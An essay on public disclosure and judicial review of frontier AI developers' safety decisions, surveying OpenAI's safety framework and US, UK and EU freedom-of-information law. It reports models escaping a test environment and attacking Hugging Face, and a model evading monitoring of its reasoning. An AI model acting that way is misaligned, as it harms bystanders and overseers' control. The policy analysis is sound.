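# Public disclosure and judicial review of AI developers' internal safety decisions

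## What an internal safety decision is, and what public bodies owe that companies do not

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Internal safety decisions are the choices about risk that their employees and executives make for every model, such as how to test it, whether it has become dangerous, and whether to release it. Most of the people whom a mistake would hurt never hear about these decisions.

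Government agencies make comparable choices when they approve a drug or license a reactor, and the law imposes duties on them when they do. Freedom-of-information (FOI) law gives anyone the right to obtain records that a public body holds, subject to listed exemptions. Other rules require the body to give reasons. Through judicial review, a court can examine whether the body decided lawfully, fairly and rationally, though the court does not remake the decision. Companies have almost none of these obligations. How far such law could apply to an AI developer depends first on what the company decides, who decides it, and what it records.

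### The decisions about one model, and the papers they leave

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because it names both the decision-makers and the documents.

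A developer first decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. A model at the "High" threshold significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, while a model at "Critical" opens an unprecedented new one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each threshold is based on a threat model, a written account of how the harm would come about. A panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves these threat models. OpenAI publishes the thresholds, but its list of planned disclosures does not include the threat models. OpenAI can also change the thresholds; the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the company's leadership decides on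 them. By August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Someone must next choose the test conditions, which heavily affect the result. A model that refuses to write attack code can still be dangerous if somebody finds a way around the refusal. OpenAI therefore prescribes testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of it. Even then, the company treats the score as a lower bound. The framework names no one who must approve a particular test's conditions or computing environment. Researchers and engineers presumably settle these things as they go, leaving behind working material such as test plans,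 configuration files, logs and chat messages.

The judgment on whether a model has crossed a threshold is more formal. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests, each with a warning score fixed in advance, and staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the advisory group. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a high score is not decisive. It can find the threshold crossed, find it not crossed, or ask for deeper study, such as trials by outside experts. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports that go to the group and the group's decision and reasoning. Of the documents in the process, these come closest to what lawyers call a decision record, the documents and reasons that were before the decision-maker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, made one such judgment public, announcing that Astra was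 the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

In a separate Safeguards Report, staff list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a protection, give evidence that the protection works, and estimate the remaining risk. The advisory group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient. One clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, must acknowledge it publicly, and must stay more protective than the rival. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It based the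 proposal on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, which aviation and nuclear engineers already use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides on release. The advisory group only recommends. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may accept its advice, reject it, or decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can call for information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Critics disagree about where the weakness lies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on developers, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the advisory group. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's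 corporate restructuring, puts more weight on the board committee, which it says has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

In its framework, OpenAI promises to keep an internal record of the advisory group's reasoning, but makes no such promise for the executive who overrules the group. The framework also doesn't provide for a minority opinion, and the group's chair makes any final decision the group needs. A dissenting employee can file a report under the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI says it will track and investigate such reports. Otherwise, written dissent would exist only in emails and messages.

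Decisions to pause a model follow the same line of authority, with even less required documentation. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Outsiders have little means of checking either company's reasons.

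Last, the developer decides what to tell people outside. It usually does this in a system card, a report published with a model that summarises its tests and safeguards. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasoning for the decision to deploy, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. System cards can include unfavourable findings. In one, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that its new model evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than its predecessor did in some tests. Readers of a card learn what the company found and concluded, but much less about who argued for what. Selected outsiders may see more. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four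 evaluation organisations access to source code, training data and conversations with its researchers. That access rests on agreements that only the parties can invoke.

### The July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never meant to release. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks and run them without the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its products, to estimate their maximum ability. It ran the tests in what it called a "highly isolated environment".

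The isolation failed, and over a weekend in July the models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI found that they also got into four accounts on four other online services. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then deactivated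 and encrypted the prototype.

Removing the refusals followed company policy, which anyone could have read in the framework from April 2025 onwards. Outsiders could not have known why OpenAI thought the environment would stay isolated, and the framework set no specific standard of isolation for such a test. The formal process of reports, advisory group and chief executive was also designed mostly for deployment, and this was a test. Staff far below the chief executive made at least one important decision. Axios reported that on 27 June, after a security alert, on-call staff judged that the evaluation need not stop. OpenAI has since changed its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to the public.

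### What a public laboratory would have owed

Suppose that a government laboratory had run the same test, with the same result.

Anyone, with or without a stake in the matter, could have asked the laboratory for its records, including the test plan, any memo on the risk of escape, and the note of what on-call staff decided on 27 June. The laboratory would have had to release them or claim an exemption, which the requester could have contested. It could probably have withheld a good deal, since details of unpatched security flaws are easy to justify keeping secret. Nobody had such a right to OpenAI's records. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that three days after the company named its models, it promised a technical report without giving a timetable, while its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI released the report in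 August, on a date and with contents of its own choosing.

The laboratory might also have had to give reasons, though this duty applies less consistently than the others. Legislatures often impose it for particular kinds of decision. English common law does not require reasons for every public decision, but its courts have required them in many situations. A company can keep its reasons private unless a law requires it to disclose them. OpenAI's promise to explain itself covers major deployments, so it did not cover the decision to run this test, and a company can change a framework it wrote itself.

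Finally, a person with a sufficient stake in the laboratory's decision could have asked a judge to examine whether officials had considered the chance that containment would fail, had evidence that it would hold, and had followed their own rules. A judge who found a serious fault would usually have set the decision aside or sent it back to the laboratory, which lawyers call a remand, rather than designing a better test. Courts do not review companies' decisions in this way. Somebody who wants to sue a developer needs to claim a legal wrong, such as a broken contract, negligence or the breach of a statute, and the court considers whether the company reasoned well only so far as that bears on the claim.

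Legislatures have begun to change this default for AI. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. A duty to publish a policy does not give the public a right to see a developer's records of a particular decision.

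### Whether developers should owe the same

The argument for extending these duties is based on consent. Nobody asked Hugging Face or the holders of the four other accounts whether they would accept the risk of OpenAI's test. Customers who think a developer takes too much risk can buy from another, but bystanders cannot avoid the risk that way. By OpenAI's own definition, the harms its framework addresses run to thousands of deaths, so its chief executive accepts the residual risk of a release mostly on other people's behalf. OpenAI's leaders have partly conceded this. InfoCom reports that they think society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* the company asks governments for common rules on the transparency and accountability of frontier laboratories. Neither statement is a request for FOI law or judicial review,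 and the proposal that InfoCom describes leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

A second argument is that outsiders know too little about what developers do. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and argued that governments should "trust but verify" developers' claims. This supports disclosure, but it gives less support to treating developers as public authorities, because they recommend other tools: published information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation, and reporting of harmful events.

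The main objection to extending these duties to developers is that public bodies owe them because of where their power comes from. A legislature gives an agency the power to tax, license or punish, and citizens cannot opt out, so they may inspect the agency's files and go to court if it exceeds that power. OpenAI cannot tax, license or punish anyone. A reviewing judge would also have no standard to apply, since no statute sets out what a developer's power is for. Risk to bystanders does not seem to be enough by itself to justify the duties. Chemical plants and airlines endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and legislatures have responded with safety rules and liability without opening company files to every member of the public.

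But that comparison can also support the opposite argument, because an airline or a nuclear operator typically needs a permit from a regulator. The regulator is a public body, so FOI law and judicial review apply to its decision that a plane or reactor is safe enough to run. With frontier models, the developer has largely made that decision itself. OpenAI borrows the safety case from aviation and nuclear power, where it commonly goes to a regulator for approval. Creating a regulator for frontier models could fill this gap and address much of the concern about consent, without giving developers the legal status of a public agency.

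Opponents also reply that markets, liability and existing regulation already discipline developers. The market argument looks weakest. OpenAI argues that competition widens users' choices and limits the concentration of power, but, as InfoCom describes its proposal, it wants common standards partly so that a company that takes more precautions does not lose ground to its rivals. This concern suggests that the market does not reliably reward caution. Liability is a stronger check. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the July incident within weeks, Axios reported, and California sued in November, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But both actions came after the damage, and a harm on the scale considered in OpenAI's framework could exceed what any company can pay for.

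The three duties can be imposed separately. People exposed to a risk have a fair claim to know what the developer knew and why it went ahead, and a legislature could give them a right to that information without deciding whether the developer wields public power. Judicial review requires more, because a judge needs a standard for judging the decision, and for a private company someone would first have to write one.

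## How freedom-of-information law works

Freedom-of-information laws let outsiders ask to see records held by governments. Congress passed the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 1966. Britain adopted its own Act in 2000, and the European Union adopted Regulation 1049/2001 a year later.

A dispute over food-stamp data shows how the American Act works. Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture which shops accepted food stamps and how much each took in from them each year from 2005 to 2010. The department released the names and addresses of about 321,000 shops but withheld the sales figures. The newspaper sued, and the case eventually changed the exemption that AI companies would be most likely to rely on.

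### From the request to the courtroom

The statute, in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, lets "any person", including foreigners and business rivals, request records. The requester only has to describe the records reasonably and follow the agency's published procedure. The Act covers executive departments, the military, government-controlled corporations and independent regulators. It does not cover Congress, the federal courts or private companies, although a company's documents can be requested once an agency holds them, as the shops' sales figures were.

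The agency then has to make reasonable efforts to find the records. It can charge commercial requesters for searching, reviewing and copying, but journalists and academic researchers only for copying. The agency must reduce or waive the fee if release would contribute significantly to public understanding of government and would not mainly serve the requester's commercial interest.

The agency must decide within 20 working days whether to comply with a request. It can take up to ten more working days if, for example, it has to collect files from field offices or consult another agency. It must then release the records "promptly", but Congress set no specific deadline for this. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must delete that part and release the rest, normally marking how much it cut and under which exemption.

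A requester who is refused has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, who has another 20 working days to answer. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), a federal ombudsman for FOIA disputes, offers mediation. OGIS (2026) reports handling 6,061 cases in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. If the agency misses its original deadline, the requester can skip the appeal and sue.

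In court, the rules favour the requester more than they do in most cases against the government. The agency has the burden of proof, and the judge decides whether the exemption applies without deferring to the agency's view. The judge can also read the disputed records in private and order their release. But judges resolve nearly all FOIA cases on written submissions, without a trial, according to *Litigation Considerations Part 2* of the Department of Justice's guide to the Act. They presume that an agency's sworn declarations are made in good faith, and a requester's speculation is not enough to rebut them.

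### Security, secrecy laws and internal advice

The Act has nine exemptions, and four of them matter most for records about AI safety. Under the FOIA Improvement Act, which the Department of Justice dates to 30 June 2016, an agency may withhold a record that fits an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. An official who wants to withhold an internal memo must therefore also explain what harm its release would cause.

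Exemption 1, which protects national security, applies only to material that officials have properly classified under an executive order whose criteria allow it to be kept secret for national defence or foreign policy. Test results showing that a model could help someone build a weapon might qualify, but only after an authorised official had classified them. Judges can check the classification, though they give substantial weight to an agency's prediction of harm and seldom overrule it.

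Exemption 3 brings in secrecy rules from other statutes. Such a statute must either leave the agency no discretion or set particular criteria for withholding, and one passed since the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must cite Exemption 3. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2025) lists dozens, including statutes that cover census returns and the location of caves. The Federal Technology Transfer Act protects confidential commercial information from joint research agreements between companies and government laboratories, and the Federal Trade Commission Act protects certain material that companies give the commission during investigations. Because the foreseeable-harm rule does not override these statutes, a legislature that wrote a broad confidentiality clause into an AI safety law could keep the records secret even where release would be harmless.

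Exemption 5 covers memos within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain. It protects legal advice and, through the deliberative process privilege, the discussion that precedes a decision. The privilege applies only to records that officials wrote before the agency decided, as part of working out what to do. It does not cover final decisions or the reasons adopted for them, usually does not cover purely factual material, and expires after 25 years. The usual justification for the privilege is the claim that disclosure has a chilling effect, meaning that people write and speak less candidly when their words may become public.

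This privilege can cover the document outsiders most want. In *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court applied it to draft opinions in which government staff had concluded that a proposed rule on industrial cooling water was likely to jeopardise protected species. Senior officials never approved the drafts, and the final opinion, issued after the rule had changed, found no such danger. At a public AI laboratory, the equivalent might be an early memo warning that a test was unsafe.

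### Commercial confidentiality after *Argus Leader*

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a ...". Congress did not define "confidential". From 1974, courts mostly treated information as confidential if its release was likely to substantially harm a company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. In 1992, the appeal court that devised this test limited it to information that the government required companies to provide. The exemption then covered any volunteered information that the company did not customarily publish.

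Argus Leader won at first under the harm test. After a two-day trial, the district judge accepted that rivals could make some use of the sales figures, but was not convinced that the harm would be substantial, and ordered their release. The Department of Agriculture decided not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a trade association for grocers, intervened and appealed.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), six Supreme Court justices discarded the harm test because they found no basis for it in the statute. Justice Gorsuch, writing for them, gave "confidential" its ordinary 1966 meaning of "private" or "secret". Information qualifies at least where it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. The shops kept their figures private and the government had long promised to do the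 same, so the Court did not decide whether a promise is always necessary. Some lower courts have since held that it is not, including in a case described by the law firm Crowell & Moring that the *Washington Post* brought against the Small Business Administration. Justice Breyer, joined by two colleagues, would have kept a weaker harm requirement, under which release must also cause the owner genuine harm, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*.

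Under the majority's test, a developer that never publishes its failed safety tests can cite that habit as evidence that the results are confidential. Under the old test, if the government had required the developer to submit the results, whoever opposed their release would have had to show that it would help rivals or impair future reporting to the government.

Agencies still have some control, because their promises affect whether information counts as confidential. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* advises them to consider whether the company customarily keeps the information private and any assurance of confidentiality the agency gave, which can be implied from how it has treated similar records. An agency can also announce in advance that it will publish what companies submit, and the information then loses its confidentiality when the agency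 receives it. Agencies have long consulted companies before releasing their information, and the grocers' appeal shows that a company can continue to oppose disclosure in court after the agency has stopped.

It is also unclear how the foreseeable-harm rule applies to Exemption 4. Two federal judges in northern California disagreed about this in late 2019. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Labor*, the judge required the agency to show harm to the companies' commercial interests, which would restore part of what the Supreme Court had removed. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense*, the judge reasoned that the loss of privacy is itself the harm, in which case the rule would add almost nothing to what Exemption 4 already requires.

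### The *Vaughn* index

A requester who sues over withheld records has to argue about documents that only the agency has read. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeal court in Washington therefore required agencies to prepare an itemised list that matches each withholding to an exemption and justifies it, according to the legal research site LLRX. Agencies normally produce this list, called a *Vaughn* index, only after a lawsuit has begun, along with a sworn declaration about how they searched and why they withheld records. An index can also group similar documents or use codes for recurring justifications, according to Department of Justice training material.

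An entry from a public AI laboratory might describe a four-page memo of 12 June from the test team to the director about whether the network isolation would hold, and claim Exemption 5 for two of its pages. The requester would learn who had raised the question, when, and with whom, even if the contents stayed secret.

A 2025 ruling illustrates how closely judges read these entries. A privacy group wanted records about intelligence agencies' purchases of Americans' personal data. According to the Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI*, Judge Cooper let the government withhold parts of some meeting minutes because the index described what the minutes covered and the declaration explained how release could expose sources. He rejected the government's claims for withholding other pages, where the Office of the Director of National Intelligence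 had written little more than that the material was classified and concerned intelligence methods.

The office had also used Exemption 5 to withhold recommendations that officials made after a briefing to Congress, arguing that release would discourage candid conversation. Cooper found this argument too generic to meet the foreseeable-harm rule. But he also denied the privacy group's motion for judgment, and he told the government to submit a better explanation for several other pages, as courts often do when an agency's index is inadequate.

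### How Britain and the European Union differ

The British and EU laws protect most of the same interests.

| Interest | US Act | UK Act | EU Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Exemption 1 | Sections 23 and 24 | Article 4(1) |
| Secrecy under another law | Exemption 3 | Section 44 | No separate exception |
| Commercial information | Exemption 4 | Sections 41 and 43 | Article 4(2) |
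| Internal deliberation | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36 | Article 4(3) |

Britain also lets anyone apply and sets a deadline of 20 working days, but its Act adds a public-interest test. Most British exemptions are "qualified", which means the authority must still release exempt information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The US Act has no general test of this kind. Once a US agency has shown that Exemption 4 applies and that release would do foreseeable harm, it may withhold the record however much the public would gain from reading it.

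Section 43 exempts trade secrets, as well as other information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice somebody's commercial interests. Both are subject to the public-interest test, so a British authority might have to release a developer's failed safety test even if doing so would reduce the developer's sales. Section 41 gives companies firmer protection by exempting information whose release would be an actionable breach of confidence. This exemption is absolute, so the Act's public-interest test does not apply, although the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence.

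Section 35 covers information about the formulation or development of government policy, whether or not its release would do harm. Section 36 covers other frank advice and debate, but generally only if a designated senior person, such as a minister, reasonably believes that release would inhibit it. Both exemptions are qualified, as is section 24 (national security). Sections 23 (information from the security services) and 44 (secrecy under other legislation) are absolute.

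Challenging a refusal is also cheaper in Britain than in the United States. After asking the authority to review its decision, a requester can complain for free to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can read the withheld papers and order their release. Either side can appeal to a tribunal. The American ombudsman can only mediate, so a requester who wants a binding order has to go to court. But a British authority may refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than a set limit, equivalent to 24 hours of staff time for central government and 18 for most other bodies.

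Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, residents and companies based in a member state access to documents that EU institutions have written or received. The institution has 15 working days to reply and can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases. It must refuse if release would undermine public security or defence. It must also refuse if release would undermine commercial interests or "seriously undermine" its decision-making, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". EU judges have made these tests easier for institutions to meet by letting them presume harm for whole categories of documents, such as merger investigation files, unless the applicant rebuts the presumption.

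An applicant who gets a refusal must first ask the institution to reconsider. The applicant can then go to the EU's General Court, which can annul the refusal, or to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding.

### Where the process breaks

The most visible failure is delay. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), US agencies took an average of 49 days to process even simple requests in fiscal year 2025, compared with 23 days in 2015. About a quarter of complex requests took more than 100 days. By the end of the year, 339,671 requests had passed their legal deadline, 27% more than a year earlier and more than three times as many as in 2015. Agencies vary a lot, and 58 of the 117 covered by the Act averaged 20 days or less on simple requests.

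Demand explains part of this, since agencies received a record 1.7 million requests, 14% more than the year before. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) finds that full-time FOIA staff at 25 large departments and agencies also fell by 16% in a year. At the Department of Commerce, which houses the government's centre for testing frontier AI models, staff fell from 89 to 66 while the backlog rose from 1,410 requests to 1,968. Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025) reports that the Department of Energy wanted to shrink its backlog by discarding old requests unless the requesters wrote in to say they were still interested.

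The law does little to punish lateness. An agency that misses its deadline usually loses the right to charge search fees and can be sued, but it can still claim every exemption. A judge may give it more time in exceptional circumstances. The Act, as published on govinfo, doesn't count a predictable workload as exceptional unless the agency is making reasonable progress on its backlog, which should be difficult to show when the backlog is growing.

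FOIA does not require an agency to create a document to answer a request. If staff agree by telephone that a dangerous test can continue, a later request may find nothing. The Department of Justice's guide cites a 2012 case in which a court declined to make the CIA search for records that the plaintiffs thought should have existed, because nothing indicated that anyone had created them. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions, but private requesters can rarely enforce it. In fiscal year 2025, agencies closed 30% of requests because they found no matching records. That figure includes poor searches and requests sent to the wrong agency, so it does not show how often officials avoid writing things down.

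Statistics on over-broad exemptions are also hard to interpret. When agencies ruled on exemptions in 2025, they released everything in 19% of cases, part of the material in 75%, and nothing in 6%. The Department of Justice combines full and partial releases to report that 94% of these requests produced records, but a partial release may be lightly or heavily redacted. Of all the requests they processed, agencies granted only 9.5% in full. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* put that share at 12% a year earlier and 16% the year before that.

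Still, most of this activity has little to do with the kinds of records that matter for AI. The Department of Homeland Security receives 60% of all requests, many of them from people seeking their own immigration files. About 85% of the exemptions that agencies cite are for privacy or law-enforcement techniques, while 6% are for internal deliberation, 0.7% for commercial information and 0.2% for national security. Rulings like Judge Cooper's are better evidence that agencies claim exemptions too broadly, because a judge has tested the claims, but the disputes that reach a judge are probably not typical.

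Finally, the system is expensive. US agencies spent about $661 million on FOIA in fiscal year 2025, or roughly $400 for each request they processed, and recovered 0.4% of that in fees. Requesters face their largest costs when they sue. A court can order the government to pay their legal fees if they substantially prevail, but they have to fund the case until then and may lose. The Argus Leader newspaper got the first ruling in its case in 2012 and lost at the Supreme Court in 2019.

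## What openness does to the quality of official decisions

Supporters of freedom-of-information laws claim that openness deters corruption, informs the public and makes officials think harder before they decide. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, because an honest official can misjudge a risk even when the public is well informed. When a body has to decide whether a dangerous test should go ahead, the quality of its reasoning matters most, but researchers have found this harder to measure than corruption or public knowledge.

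### Corruption in the American states

American states have their own freedom of information laws, and some have strengthened them. Cordis and Warren (2014), in *Sunshine as Disinfectant*, used these changes to study corruption convictions among state and local officials. Convictions roughly doubled after a state replaced a weak law with a strong one, and then declined.

Cordis and Warren argue that a stronger law first exposes corruption and then deters it. Suppose officials commit 100 corrupt acts a year and prosecutors catch 10. If the new law doubles the odds of getting caught, convictions rise to 20. If officials respond by committing only 80 acts, convictions fall to 16. Earlier researchers hadn't separated the two effects and found little impact. Cordis and Warren estimate that officials eventually committed about 20% fewer corrupt acts. Convictions of federal officials, whom the state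 laws don't cover, showed no matching change, so a general crackdown by prosecutors is a less likely explanation.

Nobody observes corrupt acts directly, though, so the 20% figure assumes that the odds of detection stayed at their new level. Convictions would also fall if officials learned to keep incriminating matters off paper. The effects were larger in states with more intense media coverage and in states whose laws held officials liable for violations, which suggests that a right to records does little unless somebody uses and enforces it. Bribery is also a fairly clearly defined crime. The threat of prosecution can't discourage badly reasoned judgments about risk in the same way, because they usually aren't crimes.

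### What the public learns

Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010), a team at University College London, studied how Britain's Freedom of Information Act had affected central government. They interviewed officials and requesters, examined press coverage, and judged the Act against six aims its supporters had set. They concluded that government had become more open and accountable, but they did not find that the Act had improved public understanding of government, participation, trust, or the quality of decisions.

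One reason is that few people file requests. Most learn what the Act has uncovered from newspapers, which tend to report the embarrassing parts. The study can't isolate the Act's influence very well, since many things affect trust in government and the researchers couldn't observe Britain without the Act. But it counts against the assumption that released records lead to public understanding without further effort.

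A published record can be close to useless if it is hard to work through. Vietnam's National Assembly posted transcripts of the sessions in which delegates question ministers, but the files ran to 200 pages or more and had inconsistent titles. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) report in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* that they and several assistants needed over a month to work out what each delegate had said. Voters can respond when someone extracts the relevant information for them. The same article cites experiments in which voters who were given candidates' criminal histories or information about incumbents' corruption punished or rewarded politicians accordingly.

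### Whether officials stop writing things down

Some of the people who complained most that Britain's Freedom of Information Act had a chilling effect had held top government posts. Tony Blair, whose government passed the Act, later called it a mistake. Gus O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, told members of Parliament that it discouraged frank written advice.

Hazell and his colleagues looked for evidence that openness leads officials to keep thinner records and found little beyond isolated cases. Officials more often blamed thin records on other causes, such as fear of leaks or lack of time. Many also thought that having no record of a challenged decision would hurt them more than having the record published.

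The House of Commons Justice Committee heard both accounts when it reviewed the Act in 2012. It could not say with any certainty whether the Act had caused a chilling effect, and it did not recommend a major weakening of the law. The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, which the government appointed in 2015, reported in 2016 that the Act was generally working well. But it was more sympathetic than the Committee to officials' worries, and it recommended clearer and stronger protection for internal discussion. The government decided not to change the law.

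All three inquiries relied heavily on what insiders told them. An official who has stopped writing candid memos has a reason to hide it, and a senior official who dislikes the Act has a reason to exaggerate its chilling effect. Since nobody can count the memos that were never written, finding "little evidence of a chilling effect" doesn't prove that officials write as freely as before.

### When publishing advice makes it worse

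The economist Andrea Prat formalised the worry about candour in *The wrong kind of transparency* (2005), which models an expert who wants outsiders to think highly of their ability. Publishing the consequences of the expert's decisions rewards being right, but publishing the expert's actions can push the expert to ignore useful private information and do whatever people expect an able expert to do.

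An invented example shows how this can happen. An agency employs equal numbers of strong and weak safety assessors, and nobody, including the assessors, can tell which are which. In a typical batch of 100 projects, 30 are dangerous and 70 are safe. A strong assessor sees warning signs in all 30 dangerous projects and in none of the safe ones. A weak assessor sees them in 24 of the dangerous projects and wrongly believes they are present in 46 of the safe ones.

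If each type of assessor reviews one batch, they will notice warning signs in 100 cases in total. The project is dangerous in 54 of those cases, so an assessor who sees warning signs should advise stopping it. But suppose assessors care only about their reputation, meaning the probability the public assigns to their being strong.

If the public learns only whether an assessor was right, assessors can expect a better reputation, meaning a higher perceived chance of being a strong assessor, if they give honest advice. Assessors who follow what they see are right 148 times out of 200, and strong assessors make 100 of those correct calls. A correct call therefore gives an assessor a reputation of 68%. A wrong call reduces it to zero, because strong assessors never make one. An assessor who sees warning signs has a 54% chance of being right if they advise a stop, so their reputation would average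 37%, compared with 31% if they approved the project.

If the public also sees the advice, it can distinguish assessors who were right about a danger (30 strong, 24 weak) from those who were right about a safe project (70 strong, 24 weak). Weak assessors raise so many alarms that a correct alarm earns a reputation of only 56%, compared with 74% for a correct approval. Advising a stop now gives an average reputation of 30%, and approving gives 34%, so the assessor approves a project they believe is probably dangerous.

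| What the public sees | Average reputation from advising a stop | Average reputation from approving |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 37% | 31% |
| Advice and outcome | 30% | 34% |
| Advice only | 30% | 70% |

If every assessor reasons this way, they approve everything. The share of correct decisions falls only from 74% to 70%, but the agency goes from catching 54 of the 60 dangerous projects to catching none. *The wrong kind of transparency* identifies a second loss: outsiders find it harder to judge who is competent. In this example, every assessor gives the same advice, so the public can't learn anything about the assessors from their results.

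The bottom row of the table illustrates a point from the 2002 version of Prat's paper, that publishing actions and publishing consequences complement each other. When the public sees an alarm but never learns whether it was justified, the assessor who raised it looks like one of the many weak assessors, and the penalty for raising an alarm becomes very large. Releasing old memos with evidence of how things turned out should therefore do less damage than releasing them alone.

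Assessors in the example conform only under some sets of numbers. If weak assessors raised fewer than 42 false alarms, an assessor would benefit from advising a stop even in public. Prat derives the general condition for conformity. Real assessors also care about preventing accidents. The example assumes that everyone eventually learns whether a stopped project was dangerous, but in practice they often don't.

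Other economists have reached different predictions by assuming that experts know how good they are. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes models in which some of these experts take contrarian positions to look clever. Publicity can also make people work harder, because outsiders can judge them more accurately. Economists call this the discipline effect. Theory alone can't settle which of these effects is larger in a real committee.

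### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, accidentally provided an unusually good test of openness. Its Federal Open Market Committee has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at a time, and meets eight times a year to set the main US interest rate. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed the tapes were then erased, but staff had kept typed transcripts. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, revealed this in October 1993 under pressure from Congress, and the Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay. Members assumed transcripts of future meetings would be published too, and the Fed made this official in February 1995.

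Researchers could therefore compare what committee members said when they thought the public would never read it with what they said once they knew it would. This was a natural experiment because outside events changed the rules, and the committee had not planned the change to suit its style of debate. Greenspan had predicted the result, telling Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

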